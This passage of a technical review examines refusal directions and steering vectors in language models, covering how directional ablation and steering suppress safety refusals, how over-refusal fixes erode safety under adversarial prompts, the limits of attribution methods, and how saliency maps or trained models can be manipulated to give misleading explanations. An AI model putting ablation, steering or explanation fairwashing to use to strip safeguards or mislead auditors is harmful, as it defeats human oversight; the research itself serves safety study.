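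But the toy model behaves in much the same way with a single mechanism. Ablating one of the five parts leaves the component along each of the others unchanged, and removing two parts lowers the score further, to 6. Checking whether the readings along the directions vary separately on ordinary prompts would distinguish the possibilities. If one rose for violence and another for fraud, they would be different signals that contribute to the same decision, whereas readings that always rose and fell together would be parts of one signal. Wollschläger and colleagues don't identify what each direction represents. They also trained every direction on the same target replies, which they had generated by steering with the difference-in-means vector, and they acknowledge that this may limit how distinct the mechanisms are. Directions trained to have an effect can also work through routes that the model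 doesn't normally use, as the previous section explained.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many dimensions an experimenter needs to steer refusal. They call a behaviour $t$-dimensionally steerable if control improves up to $t$ dimensions and then levels off, both for adding vectors to induce the behaviour and for ablating the whole subspace to suppress it. A steered reply counts as a success only if it is also coherent. They tested subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

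For refusals of harmful requests, one dimension was enough, and different ways of choosing it had similar effects. All three methods tested gave effective vectors in Qwen. In Llama, all but principal component analysis did, presumably because that method subtracts the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts before finding the main directions of variation. That average is the difference-in-means vector, so subtracting it removes the signal that the other methods use.

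Ablating even five dimensions failed to suppress what the paper calls refusal in general contexts. These subspaces came from harmless questions, each paired with a refusing reply and a helpful one, and the test prompts included an instruction to refuse every request. Ablation barely reduced refusals in Llama and made Qwen's replies incoherent. Ablating the subspaces for safety refusals also did little to suppress refusals of harmless questions under that instruction.

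The last result is consistent with Joad and colleagues' finding that some refusals survived ablation, and together they are good evidence that the usual direction doesn't control every kind of refusal. The failure of five dimensions is weaker evidence that general refusal is complex. A model that declines because its instructions tell it to may be using its ability to follow instructions, which supports many other behaviours. Wang and colleagues also took these activations from the last token of a finished reply, where the model may represent what it has just written rather than the decision to write it. A better token might reveal a simpler structure.

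One direction is probably enough to control safety refusals, and this is consistent with many different vectors being effective. Cheng and colleagues found that dissimilar refusal vectors act through largely the same later connections, which fits this account. But the fact that a direction controls safety refusals doesn't justify calling it the model's refusal direction without qualification.

### Side effects on truthfulness

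A mislabelled vector should also have side effects, because steering or ablation changes everything the vector represents. For example, Wollschläger and colleagues measured scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. In the seven models they tested, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered the score by 3.0 to 8.3 points, while ablating directions they had trained to leave replies to harmless prompts unchanged lowered it by 1.8 to 4.4 points.

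The trained directions controlled refusal about as well, so reducing refusals didn't have to cause all of the loss. The difference-in-means vector probably also included something else that mattered for truthfulness. The remaining loss is harder to interpret, because correcting a misconception often means rejecting a question's premise, which may have something in common with declining to answer.

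### Standard checks can miss a loss of safety

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of specificity. General specificity means that steering leaves fluency and unrelated abilities intact. Control specificity means that it preserves a closely related behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests when the aim is to reduce over-refusal. Robustness specificity means that it still preserves the related behaviour when the kind of input changes, including under adversarial prompts written to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Of the twelve earlier benchmarks and steering methods reviewed in the paper, eight included some general check, two at least partly checked a related behaviour, and none checked robustness.

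The researchers used five steering methods to reduce over-refusal in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the changes after steering with difference-in-means vectors, on scales from 0 to 1. The researchers had included refusals of harmful prompts in the training examples so that the vectors would preserve those refusals.

| Model | Harmless prompts answered | General knowledge | Safety on plain harmful prompts | Safety on adversarial prompts |
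|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.08 | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.10 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.32 | +0.01 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.18 | 0.00 | +0.04 | −0.16 |

Safety here is the share of replies that a classifier did not label harmful. Across all five methods, safety on plain harmful prompts changed by −0.10 to +0.05, and most of the drops were not statistically significant. On adversarial prompts, safety fell by 0.05 to 0.30 in all 20 combinations of model and method. Someone who ran only the usual checks would have concluded that most of these vectors reduced over-refusal and did nothing else.

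The general checks did reveal a different problem with one method, which trains a vector directly on example replies. It lowered Qwen's general-knowledge score from 0.62 to 0.33, yet had the smallest loss on adversarial prompts of all 20 combinations, so good results on one kind of check are weak evidence of good results on the others.

Goyal and Daumé suggest that the effect arises because adversarial versions of harmful prompts lie closer to harmless prompts than the plain versions do. In a two-dimensional projection of Qwen's activations at one layer, they were much closer. Suppose a model refuses when its reading along a direction exceeds 2. A plain harmful prompt has a reading of 3, an adversarial one 2.2, and a harmless question about killing a process 2.3. Subtracting 0.5 from each reading gives 2.5, 1.7 and 1.8. The model now answers the harmless question and still refuses the plain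 harmful prompt, but it no longer refuses the adversarial one.

In this example, the vector changes only refusal. It makes the model less safe because the same change that fixed over-refusal also stops the model from refusing a harmful prompt near the threshold. Labeling the vector "over-refusal" would be a mistake, because it represents something that harmless and harmful prompts share. Plainly harmful prompts are a poor test of that label, because they are so far above the threshold that the model still refuses them after a moderate push. A specificity test needs control prompts close enough to the threshold for the outcome to change, or it should measure the probability of refusal rather than count refusals.

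### Vectors for other traits also change refusals

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, looked instead at how other vectors affect refusal. They built vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness from pairs of multiple-choice prompts that were identical except for the answer letter. They then steered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters with these vectors and measured how often the models gave unsafe replies to harmful requests.

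The vectors changed safety in all six models, typically by less than 15 percentage points on plain harmful requests and by more on adversarial ones. A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of its effect on safety. A vector for hostility to LGBTQ rights made models safer by this measure, while one for self-awareness made them less safe. In the Qwen models, the hostility vector also sharply increased false refusals of harmless requests, and the self-awareness vector reduced them.

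A trait vector's similarity to the refusal direction predicted its effect on safety much better. In five of the six models, cosine similarity explained at least 85% of the variation in the size of that effect. In the smallest model, Qwen 3B, it explained 2%. These figures come from one of three test settings, which the researchers chose because the effect was clearest there, so they may overstate the relationship. Matching the prompts in pairs evidently didn't prevent the trait vectors from overlapping with the refusal direction, perhaps because the model represents the traits and refusal in related ways.

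If the overlap caused the change in safety, removing it should prevent the change. Li and colleagues subtracted from each vector its component along the refusal direction, as directional ablation does with an activation. This reduced the average change in safety by only 11–25%, depending on the model. The overlap is therefore a good marker for vectors that affect safety, as the 85% shows, but most of the effect came from something else. They suggest that the vectors may overlap with other refusal directions, or that later layers may restore the removed component. Either way, showing that a direction predicts an effect well is much weaker evidence than showing that the effect disappears when the direction is removed.

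Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, then trained a direction so that removing it from a trait vector would restore refusals of harmful requests, preserve the vector's intended effect and not increase false refusals. Removing the standard refusal direction undid 13% of the average loss of safety in Qwen 7B, 45% in Qwen 14B and 15% in Llama 8B. Removing the trained direction undid 93% of the loss in Llama and all of it in both Qwen models.

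They conclude that the part of a trait vector that reduces safety is separable from the part that produces the trait. The result is encouraging for practical use, but it doesn't prove that the learned direction caused the original loss of safety. Subtracting a component from a steering vector is the same as adding one in the opposite direction, so the correction may partly work by promoting refusal. In both Qwen models, the corrected vector made the model safer than it had been without any steering, which removing a harmful component wouldn't do by itself. The training objective also rewards higher probabilities for typical refusal words. A good control would add the same correction to the unsteered model. If refusals increased there too, part of the improvement would come from the added component rather than from removing a harmful one.

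### Which behaviours to use as controls

The specificity formula from the section on adding and removing directions requires control behaviours. Arithmetic and general knowledge are common choices, but a vector could leave both unchanged and still represent harmfulness, terseness or a tendency to say "No". Behaviours that a mislabelled refusal vector would probably change are more useful controls.

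| Control behaviour | What a change would suggest |
|---|---|
| Declining because a question is ambiguous or needs an ability the model lacks | The vector affects declining in general, not only safety refusals |
| Judging whether a request is harmful, with neutral answers whose meanings the experimenter swaps | The vector affects the perception of harm |
| Answering factual yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "no" | The vector promotes the word "No" |
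| Length, tone and formality of ordinary answers | The vector carries differences in style between the two sets of prompts |
| Correcting false premises, as in TruthfulQA | The vector affects disagreement or truthfulness |
| Fluency, arithmetic and general knowledge | The intervention damages the model more broadly |

The test should also cover harmful and harmless prompts near the refusal threshold, including existing sets of adversarial prompts. Whether a changed response to these prompts counts as a side effect depends on what the vector is claimed to represent. A vector claimed to represent refusal should change all refusals near the threshold, and is incomplete if it changes only some of them. A vector claimed to represent over-refusal should change only refusals of harmless prompts.

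Reporting each behaviour separately would also help, because an average can hide a large change in one control behaviour when most others stay the same. The steering strengths should be moderate enough that the model neither refuses everything nor writes gibberish.

Finally, an experiment should measure how vectors for refusal, terseness, disagreement and perceived harm each affect every one of these behaviours, and report the results in a table with one row per vector and one column per behaviour. If the refusal vector changes refusals far more than it changes anything else, and the other vectors mostly change their own behaviours, the refusal label is well supported. If most of the rows look alike, there are several ways to make the model refuse, but it remains unclear which of the vectors, if any, stands for refusal. Joad and colleagues come closest to such a table, but all their vectors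 are for kinds of refusal, so the comparison with unrelated concepts is still missing.

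## Why several explanations can fit the same behaviour

Running more steering experiments may not settle which vector stands for refusal, because different explanations can predict the same results. An explanation is identifiable only if the available observations rule out all the others. Steering vectors often aren't identifiable, since many vectors can have the same effect. Conversely, models that behave differently can get the same attribution scores.

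### Different models with the same scores

The invented prompt from the first section has two suspicious words, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal 1 when the corresponding words are present. The table shows three ways a model's refusal score could depend on them. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same attributions here.

| Refusal score | Attribution of each word | Effect of deleting one word |
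|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough: $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ | ½ | 0 |
| Each word adds half: $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | ½ | −½ |
| Both words are necessary: $x_1 x_2$ | ½ | −1 |

A developer can't tell from the scores whether removing one word would end the refusal, but could find out by deleting that word and rerunning the prompt.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result of this kind for every attribution method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Completeness means that the scores add up to the output minus its baseline value. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

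The proof is easiest to follow for a model that depends on a single feature through a function $g$. The two properties then force the score to be

$$\phi = g(x) - \mathbb{E}[g(X)]$$

where $x$ is the feature's actual value and $X$ is drawn from the baseline. The score depends on the output at $x$ and on the average output over the baseline, so it carries no information about how the output changes near $x$. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. One function rises steadily from 0 to 1, another reaches 1 halfway and stays there, and a third climbs to 2 halfway and falls back to 1. All three get a score of 1, but a slight increase in the feature at the input would raise the output of the steadily rising function, leave the flat one unchanged and lower the falling one. Conversely, two functions that are identical around the input can have different scores because they differ at the baseline.

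The theorem needs two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood in question. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. Now suppose a user has to decide from the scores whether a model has local behaviour A or B. Let $p_A$ be the user's lowest chance of being right over all models with behaviour A, and $p_B$ the same for B. Then

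$$p_A + p_B \le 1$$

which is no better than flipping a coin.

Integrated gradients are both complete and linear, so *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) is wrong to summarise the theorem as showing that these properties are incompatible. The theorem also doesn't cover plain gradients, which aren't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients always reveal whether a model is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature. The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in the class, including many that training might never produce.

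The failure also occurs outside contrived models. For a simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$ with random $a$, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the score has the opposite sign to the slope for between a quarter and half of the models. They also trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the scores could be used to tell which way to change a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but not on images. None of the datasets contained text, and the changes were at most half of a feature's range, whereas deleting a word removes the feature completely. The theorem doesn't formally cover words that are either present or absent, but the table above shows the same ambiguity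 for them.

Their remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and query the model repeatedly. Suppose the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit of the feature. The chance that $n$ random queries detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ within distance $\delta$ is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries give a 92% chance. Covering ten features jointly takes about 20,000 queries, so the method soon becomes impractical for long inputs. But a seven-word prompt has only 128 versions, from the full prompt to one with every word deleted. A researcher could run all of them, although the usual doubts about testing with broken sentences would still apply.

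Another option is to score groups of words. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions when features are correlated, and that scores for groups can succeed. The table could include a score for the pair of words, equal to the effect of both together minus the sum of their separate effects. This score would be −1 if either word is enough, 0 if each adds half, and 1 if both are necessary.

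When two features are strongly correlated, retraining the same kind of model may change which feature it relies on more. Any single ranking that puts one feature above the other must then be wrong about one of the models. Caraker and colleagues give a computer-checked proof of a precise version of this claim, and they found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. This limits claims about what a training method produces, such as "models trained on these examples refuse because of this word". A ranking can still be faithful to one particular chat model, which is usually what a developer wants.

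### Different steering vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can't determine a steering vector uniquely. Let $o(h)$ be the model's outputs when the activation at some layer is $h$. The Jacobian $J$ is the table of slopes that shows how much each output changes with each coordinate of $h$. For a small push,

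$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

If $J v_0 = 0$, then $J(v + v_0) = Jv$, so adding $v_0$ to the steering vector $v$ has no first-order effect. All such vectors $v_0$ form the null space of $J$.

Suppose there are two coordinates and one output, with $J = (1, 0)$. The vectors (2, 0) and (2, 5) both change the output by 2, because the second coordinate has no effect. Yet their cosine similarity is only $2/\sqrt{29}$, or about 0.37.

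Several explanations will inevitably fit the same refusal behaviour if the researcher measures only one number, such as the log-probability that the reply begins "I cannot". The Jacobian of that number with respect to the activations has a single row, so in a model with 4,096 activation coordinates, the vectors that can be added without changing the number to first order span at least 4,095 dimensions. It is therefore unsurprising that Cheng and colleagues found dissimilar vectors that all changed refusals.

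Venkatesh and Kurapath make the stronger claim that many vectors are indistinguishable even to someone who observes every output on every prompt. Their claim requires activation directions that have no effect on any output. A language model assigns a score to each of perhaps 50,000 tokens, far more than it has activation coordinates, so the algebra alone doesn't guarantee that such directions exist.

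Venkatesh and Kurapath base their claim that the null space is large on activations. By their threshold, activations vary appreciably in only 57–63 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and 116–139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. But a direction along which activations rarely vary could still have a strong effect if someone pushed the model along it, as with the dormant directions of Makelov and colleagues. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge they didn't check whether the dimensions they identified match the Jacobian's null space.

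The Jacobian also changes from prompt to prompt. If it is (1, 0) on one prompt and (1, 1) on another, the vector (2, 0) changes the output by 2 on both, while (2, 5) changes it by 2 on the first and 7 on the second. Varied prompts can therefore distinguish vectors that have the same effect on one prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath correctly reply that more prompts don't help if all the Jacobians share the same null space, but whether they do has to be measured.

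The paper's second argument is that one can transform the activations and rewrite the next layer's weights to compensate. As the paper acknowledges, this changes the weights, so it doesn't show that a vector is ambiguous in a fixed model.

### Testing the equivalence in real models

Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, but not refusal. They added a random perpendicular vector to each steering vector, steered again, and compared the trait scores of the replies. Most of the differences between average scores were less than 0.2 times the scores' typical spread, which is a small effect size by the usual convention. They conclude that the vectors were practically equivalent, but the experiments don't establish this.

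The result is hard to interpret because the added vectors had a length of one in the main comparison, but the paper doesn't give the length of the steering vectors. If a steering vector has a length of 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length one leaves a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the original, so similar behaviour would be expected. If the steering vector also has a length of one, the similarity drops to 0.71, and similar behaviour would be much more interesting.

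A separate test used vectors of equal length and measured the model's next-token scores directly. Adding the perpendicular vector moved these scores 0.54 to 1.05 times as far as steering did. A vector in the null space would hardly have moved them, so the random vectors were not examples of the equivalence that the proof describes.

The paper emphasises a different ratio from this test. Adding the perpendicular vector moved the scores 0.67–0.73 times as far in Qwen, and 0.47–0.68 times as far in Llama, as replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length. But even a model equally sensitive to every direction would give a ratio of about $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, because if $v$ has length one, $v + v_\perp$ is a distance of 1 from $v$, while a random vector of the same length as $v$ is about $\sqrt{2}$ away. The lower ratios in Llama probably arise because the steering vectors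 there had larger effects than random ones, which is evidence that direction matters.

The paper also has no table comparing trait scores with and without steering. If steering barely changed the scores, any two vectors would look equivalent. Two of the vectors compared had a cosine similarity of −0.54 and still produced similar scores. The null-space argument could explain this, since (2, 5) and (2, −5) have a cosine similarity of −0.72 but the same effect when $J = (1, 0)$. The scores could also be similar because neither vector had much effect. Distinguishing between these explanations requires an unsteered baseline.

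A small effect size doesn't prove that two vectors are equivalent. If steering raises a trait by 0.2 standard deviations and the altered vector falls short by 0.2, the "small" difference is the whole effect. With 100 independent replies per vector, a measured difference of 0.1 would also be compatible with a true difference anywhere from about −0.18 to 0.38. To test equivalence, researchers would need to set a limit in advance, such as a tenth of the steering effect, and check that the whole uncertainty range lies within it. Some of the differences in the paper were also larger, at about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness.

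The algebra for a single refusal score holds regardless of these problems. It is still unclear how much ambiguity remains when researchers measure many outputs on many prompts, and these experiments provide little evidence about that.

### Reading a concept and carrying it

Two vectors for the same concept can also differ because one is good for detecting the concept in an activation (a reading vector) and the other describes how the activation changes when the concept is present (a carrying vector).

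Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained the difference for brain recordings. Suppose one sensor picks up a signal $s$ plus noise $d$, such as a heartbeat, and another picks up only the noise:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Subtracting the second sensor's recording from the first's recovers the signal exactly, so the best reading vector is (1, −1). But when the signal rises by 1, only the first recording changes, so the carrying vector, which Haufe and colleagues call the signal's pattern, is (1, 0). Treating the weights (1, −1) as a map of the signal would wrongly place it at both sensors. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place.

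The sensor that looks useless can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, two groups of recordings differ on average only at the first sensor, but the best linear classifier gives the second sensor twice as much weight because this cancels correlated noise. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the true group, compared with 0.83 for the first sensor alone and 0.04 for the second alone.

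Multiplying a reading vector by the covariance matrix of the data converts it into a carrying vector. If the signal has variance 1 and the independent noise has variance 4, then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This explains why, in the first section's two-dimensional example, the difference-in-means vector (2, 0) classed a prompt as harmful and the probe vector (2.67, −1.33) classed it as harmless. Multiplying the probe vector by the within-group covariance gives (2, 0), so both vectors describe the same data. The probe is better for classifying the prompt, while the difference in means better shows how harmful and harmless activations differ.

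Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied the distinction to concept vectors in image classifiers. They showed that when a concept is either present or absent, its carrying vector is the difference in means. They also planted concepts in images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin, and took the resulting change in activations as the true direction. Difference-in-means vectors matched this direction better than probe vectors did in every convolutional layer of one network, although the probes were better at detecting the concept. The closer match is partly due to how the true direction was defined, since it was also a difference between activations with and without the concept.

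A test with synthetic birds avoids that problem. Each class had one defining part, such as a wing or a beak, and the other parts were random, so the classifier had to rely on the defining part. The TCAV sensitivity test gave the correct answer for every class when it used difference-in-means vectors. When it used probe vectors, it understated the classifier's dependence on the defining part in two of the three networks. The probes' weights had picked up unrelated variation, some of which pointed in the opposite direction.

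The choice matters for steering too. Suppose later layers base refusal on $h_1 - h_2$ and use $h_2$ to set the tone of the reply. Adding the reading vector (1, −1) raises the refusal score by 2 but also changes the tone, whereas adding (2, 0) raises the score by 2 without changing the tone. A probe's direction, which Kazei used for steering, may therefore have side effects that a difference in means doesn't. But a difference in means also includes any other differences between the two sets of prompts, such as style.

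Attribution has a version of the same problem. If a model computes $x_1 - x_2$, its gradients are equally large for both features. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) counts this as a failure because the method assigns importance to a feature that is unrelated to the target. But changing $x_2$ changes the output, so the score is faithful to the model. It is misleading only if someone concludes that $x_2$ itself contains information about the target. Similarly, a model might react less strongly to "kill" when technical words such as "process" are present. A faithful attribution would then give "process" a negative score, although the word alone is not evidence about harm.

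### Dead salmons and four kinds of failure

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in emotional social situations. A standard analysis tested many spots in the scan without correcting for the number of tests, so it found some that appeared to predict those situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks often make similar mistakes. It calls a result a dead salmon if the same analysis produces an explanation for a system known to lack the proposed mechanism, such as a network with random weights.

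The paper tests this with probes. One set, trained on BERT's activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, did much better than guessing at every layer. But when the researchers trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, the probes on the real model did not do significantly better at any layer. For parts of speech, they did better only at the middle layers. Another probe predicted the location of places from their names in a small Pythia model. The word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and 38% could still be explained after the embeddings passed through random layers. The trained model clearly beat the random version only in its final layers.

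These comparisons show that much of the information was already in the words, so guessing is too low a baseline for claims about what a model has learned. The other layers may still contain that information.

The paper distinguishes four types of failure. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to a refusal direction.

| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Example for refusal |
|---|---|---|
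| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random seed or uncorrected tests | Another set of harmful prompts gives a different vector |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly | No single direction accounts for every kind of refusal |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Dissimilar vectors cause the same refusals |
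| Mismatch of measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and claims another | A probe detects harm, and the researcher concludes that the model uses what the probe reads |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls non-identifiability, where several explanations fit a trained model equally well, the common root of the field's problems. Its probing results only weakly support this claim because, by the paper's own account, they mostly illustrate other failures. Ordinary statistical practice deals with estimation error, and tests on random networks expose many mismatches between what was measured and what is claimed, but neither helps with non-identifiability.

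The paper traces non-identifiability to two sources. Underspecification means that the evidence is too weak to choose between explanations, which mainly affects probes, attributions and SAEs. Overdetermination means that the model contains several mechanisms, each sufficient for the behaviour, which mainly affects ablation and circuit tracing. The vectors (2, 0) and (2, 5) illustrate underspecification. The model's only mechanism uses the first coordinate, which is 2 in both, so the measured output can't show which vector matches the mechanism.

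A small example in the paper illustrates overdetermination. Adapted to refusal, the example has two components, A and B, that each become active on harmful prompts, and the model refuses if either is active. If a researcher tests a circuit by switching off everything outside it, {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. Ablating one component at a time is even more misleading, because the model still refuses, so each component looks irrelevant.

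A different intervention, activating A on a harmless prompt, makes the model refuse, which wouldn't happen if {B} were the correct explanation. Activating B rules out {A} in the same way, leaving only {A, B}. The researcher knows which interventions to try in this example, but finding the right one is much harder in a large model, where a backup mechanism may operate only on certain prompts.

### Useful without being unique

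The paper recommends addressing underspecification by restricting the kinds of explanation researchers consider, for instance by preferring simple ones, and addressing overdetermination by asking more questions of the model. Asking fewer questions never helps, because an explanation that answers all the questions also answers any subset of them. Better questions can also reduce underspecification. In the Python example, replacing words distinguished three hypotheses that predicted identical deletion scores.

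When ambiguity remains, the paper recommends that researchers report every explanation that still fits, not just the one their method happened to return. It also calls for uncertainty ranges and a comparison with randomised models. The comparison can take fairly little compute, because 20 randomised versions are enough to reach a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048.

Venkatesh and Kurapath list assumptions under which a steering vector would be unique. The concepts could be statistically independent, the vector could have few non-zero coordinates, its relation to vectors in other layers could be known, or the concept could stay the same across settings while everything irrelevant changed. They didn't test any of these. Varying the setting seems the most practical option for refusal. A researcher could compute vectors from requests about crime, medicine and computer security, phrased as questions and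 as commands, and check whether a common component accounts for the effect on refusals in all of them.

A pragmatic reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely accepts this and treats explanations as tools for prediction and control, but adds that their usefulness should also be compared with a random baseline. For example, a developer who wants a warning before a model refuses can use any vector that predicts refusals well on the relevant prompts.

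The vectors (2, 0) and (2, 5) worked equally well on prompts where the Jacobian was (1, 0), but their effects differed by a factor of 3.5 on prompts where it was (1, 1). A developer who tested only the first kind of prompt would have had no reason to prefer either vector and no warning that the choice mattered. A successful test therefore establishes a vector's usefulness only for the kinds of prompts tested. It is also not enough to show that the model refuses because of that vector, since the other vector may have passed the same test.

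## Stability under new samples, paraphrases and deliberate manipulation

When several explanations fit the same behaviour, choices unrelated to the model can determine which one a method returns. Stability tests, which Barez and colleagues recommend, check for this by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the sample of prompts or the wording of a request. A method that always highlighted the first word of the prompt would pass easily, so passing doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. A faithful explanation may also fail, because it should change if the model's computation does.

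### Saliency maps that change while the output stays the same

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. To cancel the shift $m$, they changed the constants (biases) that the first layer adds to its inputs:

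$$b_2 = b_1 - w \cdot m$$

The two networks have the same weights, outputs and gradients. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation gave the same maps for both, but gradient times input did not. Suppose the first network's output is $2x_1 + 3x_2$ and the image is (1, 0), so gradient times input gives scores of (2, 0). Subtracting 1 from each pixel shifts the image to (0, −1). The second network's output is $2x_1 + 3x_2 + 5$, which is still 2, but the scores are now (0, −3), so the only nonzero score has moved from the first pixel to the second.

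The integrated gradients maps changed when the baseline was zero but not when it was the darkest pixel value, which shifts with the image. The change with zeros is partly due to comparing against different reference images, since zero means black for the first network and white for the second. But when the shift was a chequered pattern instead of a constant, the pattern appeared in the maps with both baselines. In a prompt, the equivalent arbitrary choice is the embedding that stands for an absent word. If the words credited with a refusal change between reasonable baselines, a study should report all of the results.

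Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the network fixed and changed the image slightly. They computed saliency maps for 512 correctly classified photographs using plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. An algorithm then adjusted the pixels in 300 small steps to make each map as different as possible without changing the predicted label. In one example, the map for a trailer truck moved to a cloud above the truck. Of the three methods, integrated gradients was the hardest to manipulate.

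Even raising or lowering each pixel's brightness by 8 levels at random left fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000. This measure overstates the problem, because neighbouring pixels can swap ranks while the same region remains highlighted. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that a manipulator can even choose the new map. They adjusted an image $x'$, starting from the original $x$, to minimise

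$$\lVert h(x') - h^t \rVert^2 + \gamma \, \lVert g(x') - g(x) \rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the map, $h^t$ is the target map, $g$ is the network's output and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two aims. They tested six methods on 100 images each. A photograph of a dog, with hardly visible changes, received the map of a cat. The predicted class never changed.

Dombrowski and colleagues trace this to curvature. All the inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction without changing the output. The units in their networks have a kink in their response, so the surface has kinks too. They therefore replaced each unit's response with a smooth curve, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta x})$, when computing the map. They prove that the largest possible change in the gradient's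 direction is proportional to $\beta$, and in their experiments a small $\beta$ recovered the original maps. But the smoothed map describes a smoothed copy of the network, so researchers still need to test it against the original network.

### An unstable method or an unstable model

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that their results don't mean the methods are broken. A gradient measures how sensitive the network is at one particular input, and it can be correct at both the original and the altered image if the network's sensitivity changes abruptly between them.

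Suppose a prompt contains two alarming words with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its refusal score is the larger strength. If one wording gives (1.00, 0.99) and a paraphrase gives (0.99, 1.00), the score is 1.00 both times.

| Method | Original wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) |
| Integrated gradients from zero | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) |
| Shapley values | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |

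The gradient is correct for both wordings, because a very slight change in the weaker word has no effect on the score. But deleting either word alone leaves a score of at least 0.99, so a developer who concluded from the gradient that the first word caused the refusal would find that deleting it doesn't prevent the refusal. Shapley values are more stable here because they measure the effect of removing words, which hardly differs between the two wordings.

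The output alone can't show whether the model's computation has changed. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* describes a small test with images altered so that a classifier mistook them for zebras. Their concept scores were distributed differently from those of real zebra images, and the paper suggests using such differences to detect tampering. An explanation that stayed the same for both kinds of image would have missed this difference.

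Developers who control a model's training could also manipulate its explanations. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) argues on theoretical grounds that training can give a model arbitrary explanations. Realistic inputs lie on a thin surface in the space of possible inputs, and the model's slopes at right angles to that surface can take any value. For example, if $x_2$ is zero on every realistic input, the models $x_1$ and $x_1 + 100x_2$ give the same outputs on those inputs, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 100).

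A user can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel, so the image attacks have no exact counterpart for prompts. Paraphrases are the nearest equivalent. The argument about training probably still applies to language models, because their gradients describe the effects of small changes in embeddings that no real prompt can produce.

### Concept vectors from new examples

A concept vector depends on a sample of prompts, and another sample gives a somewhat different vector. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, derived how much it varies. If the two groups contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ examples and have covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, the covariance of the difference-in-means vector is

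$$\frac{\Sigma_1}{n_1} + \frac{\Sigma_2}{n_2}$$

It follows that two vectors from separate samples, with $n$ prompts in each group, have a cosine similarity of roughly

$$\frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\lVert \mu \rVert^2 + 2T/n}$$

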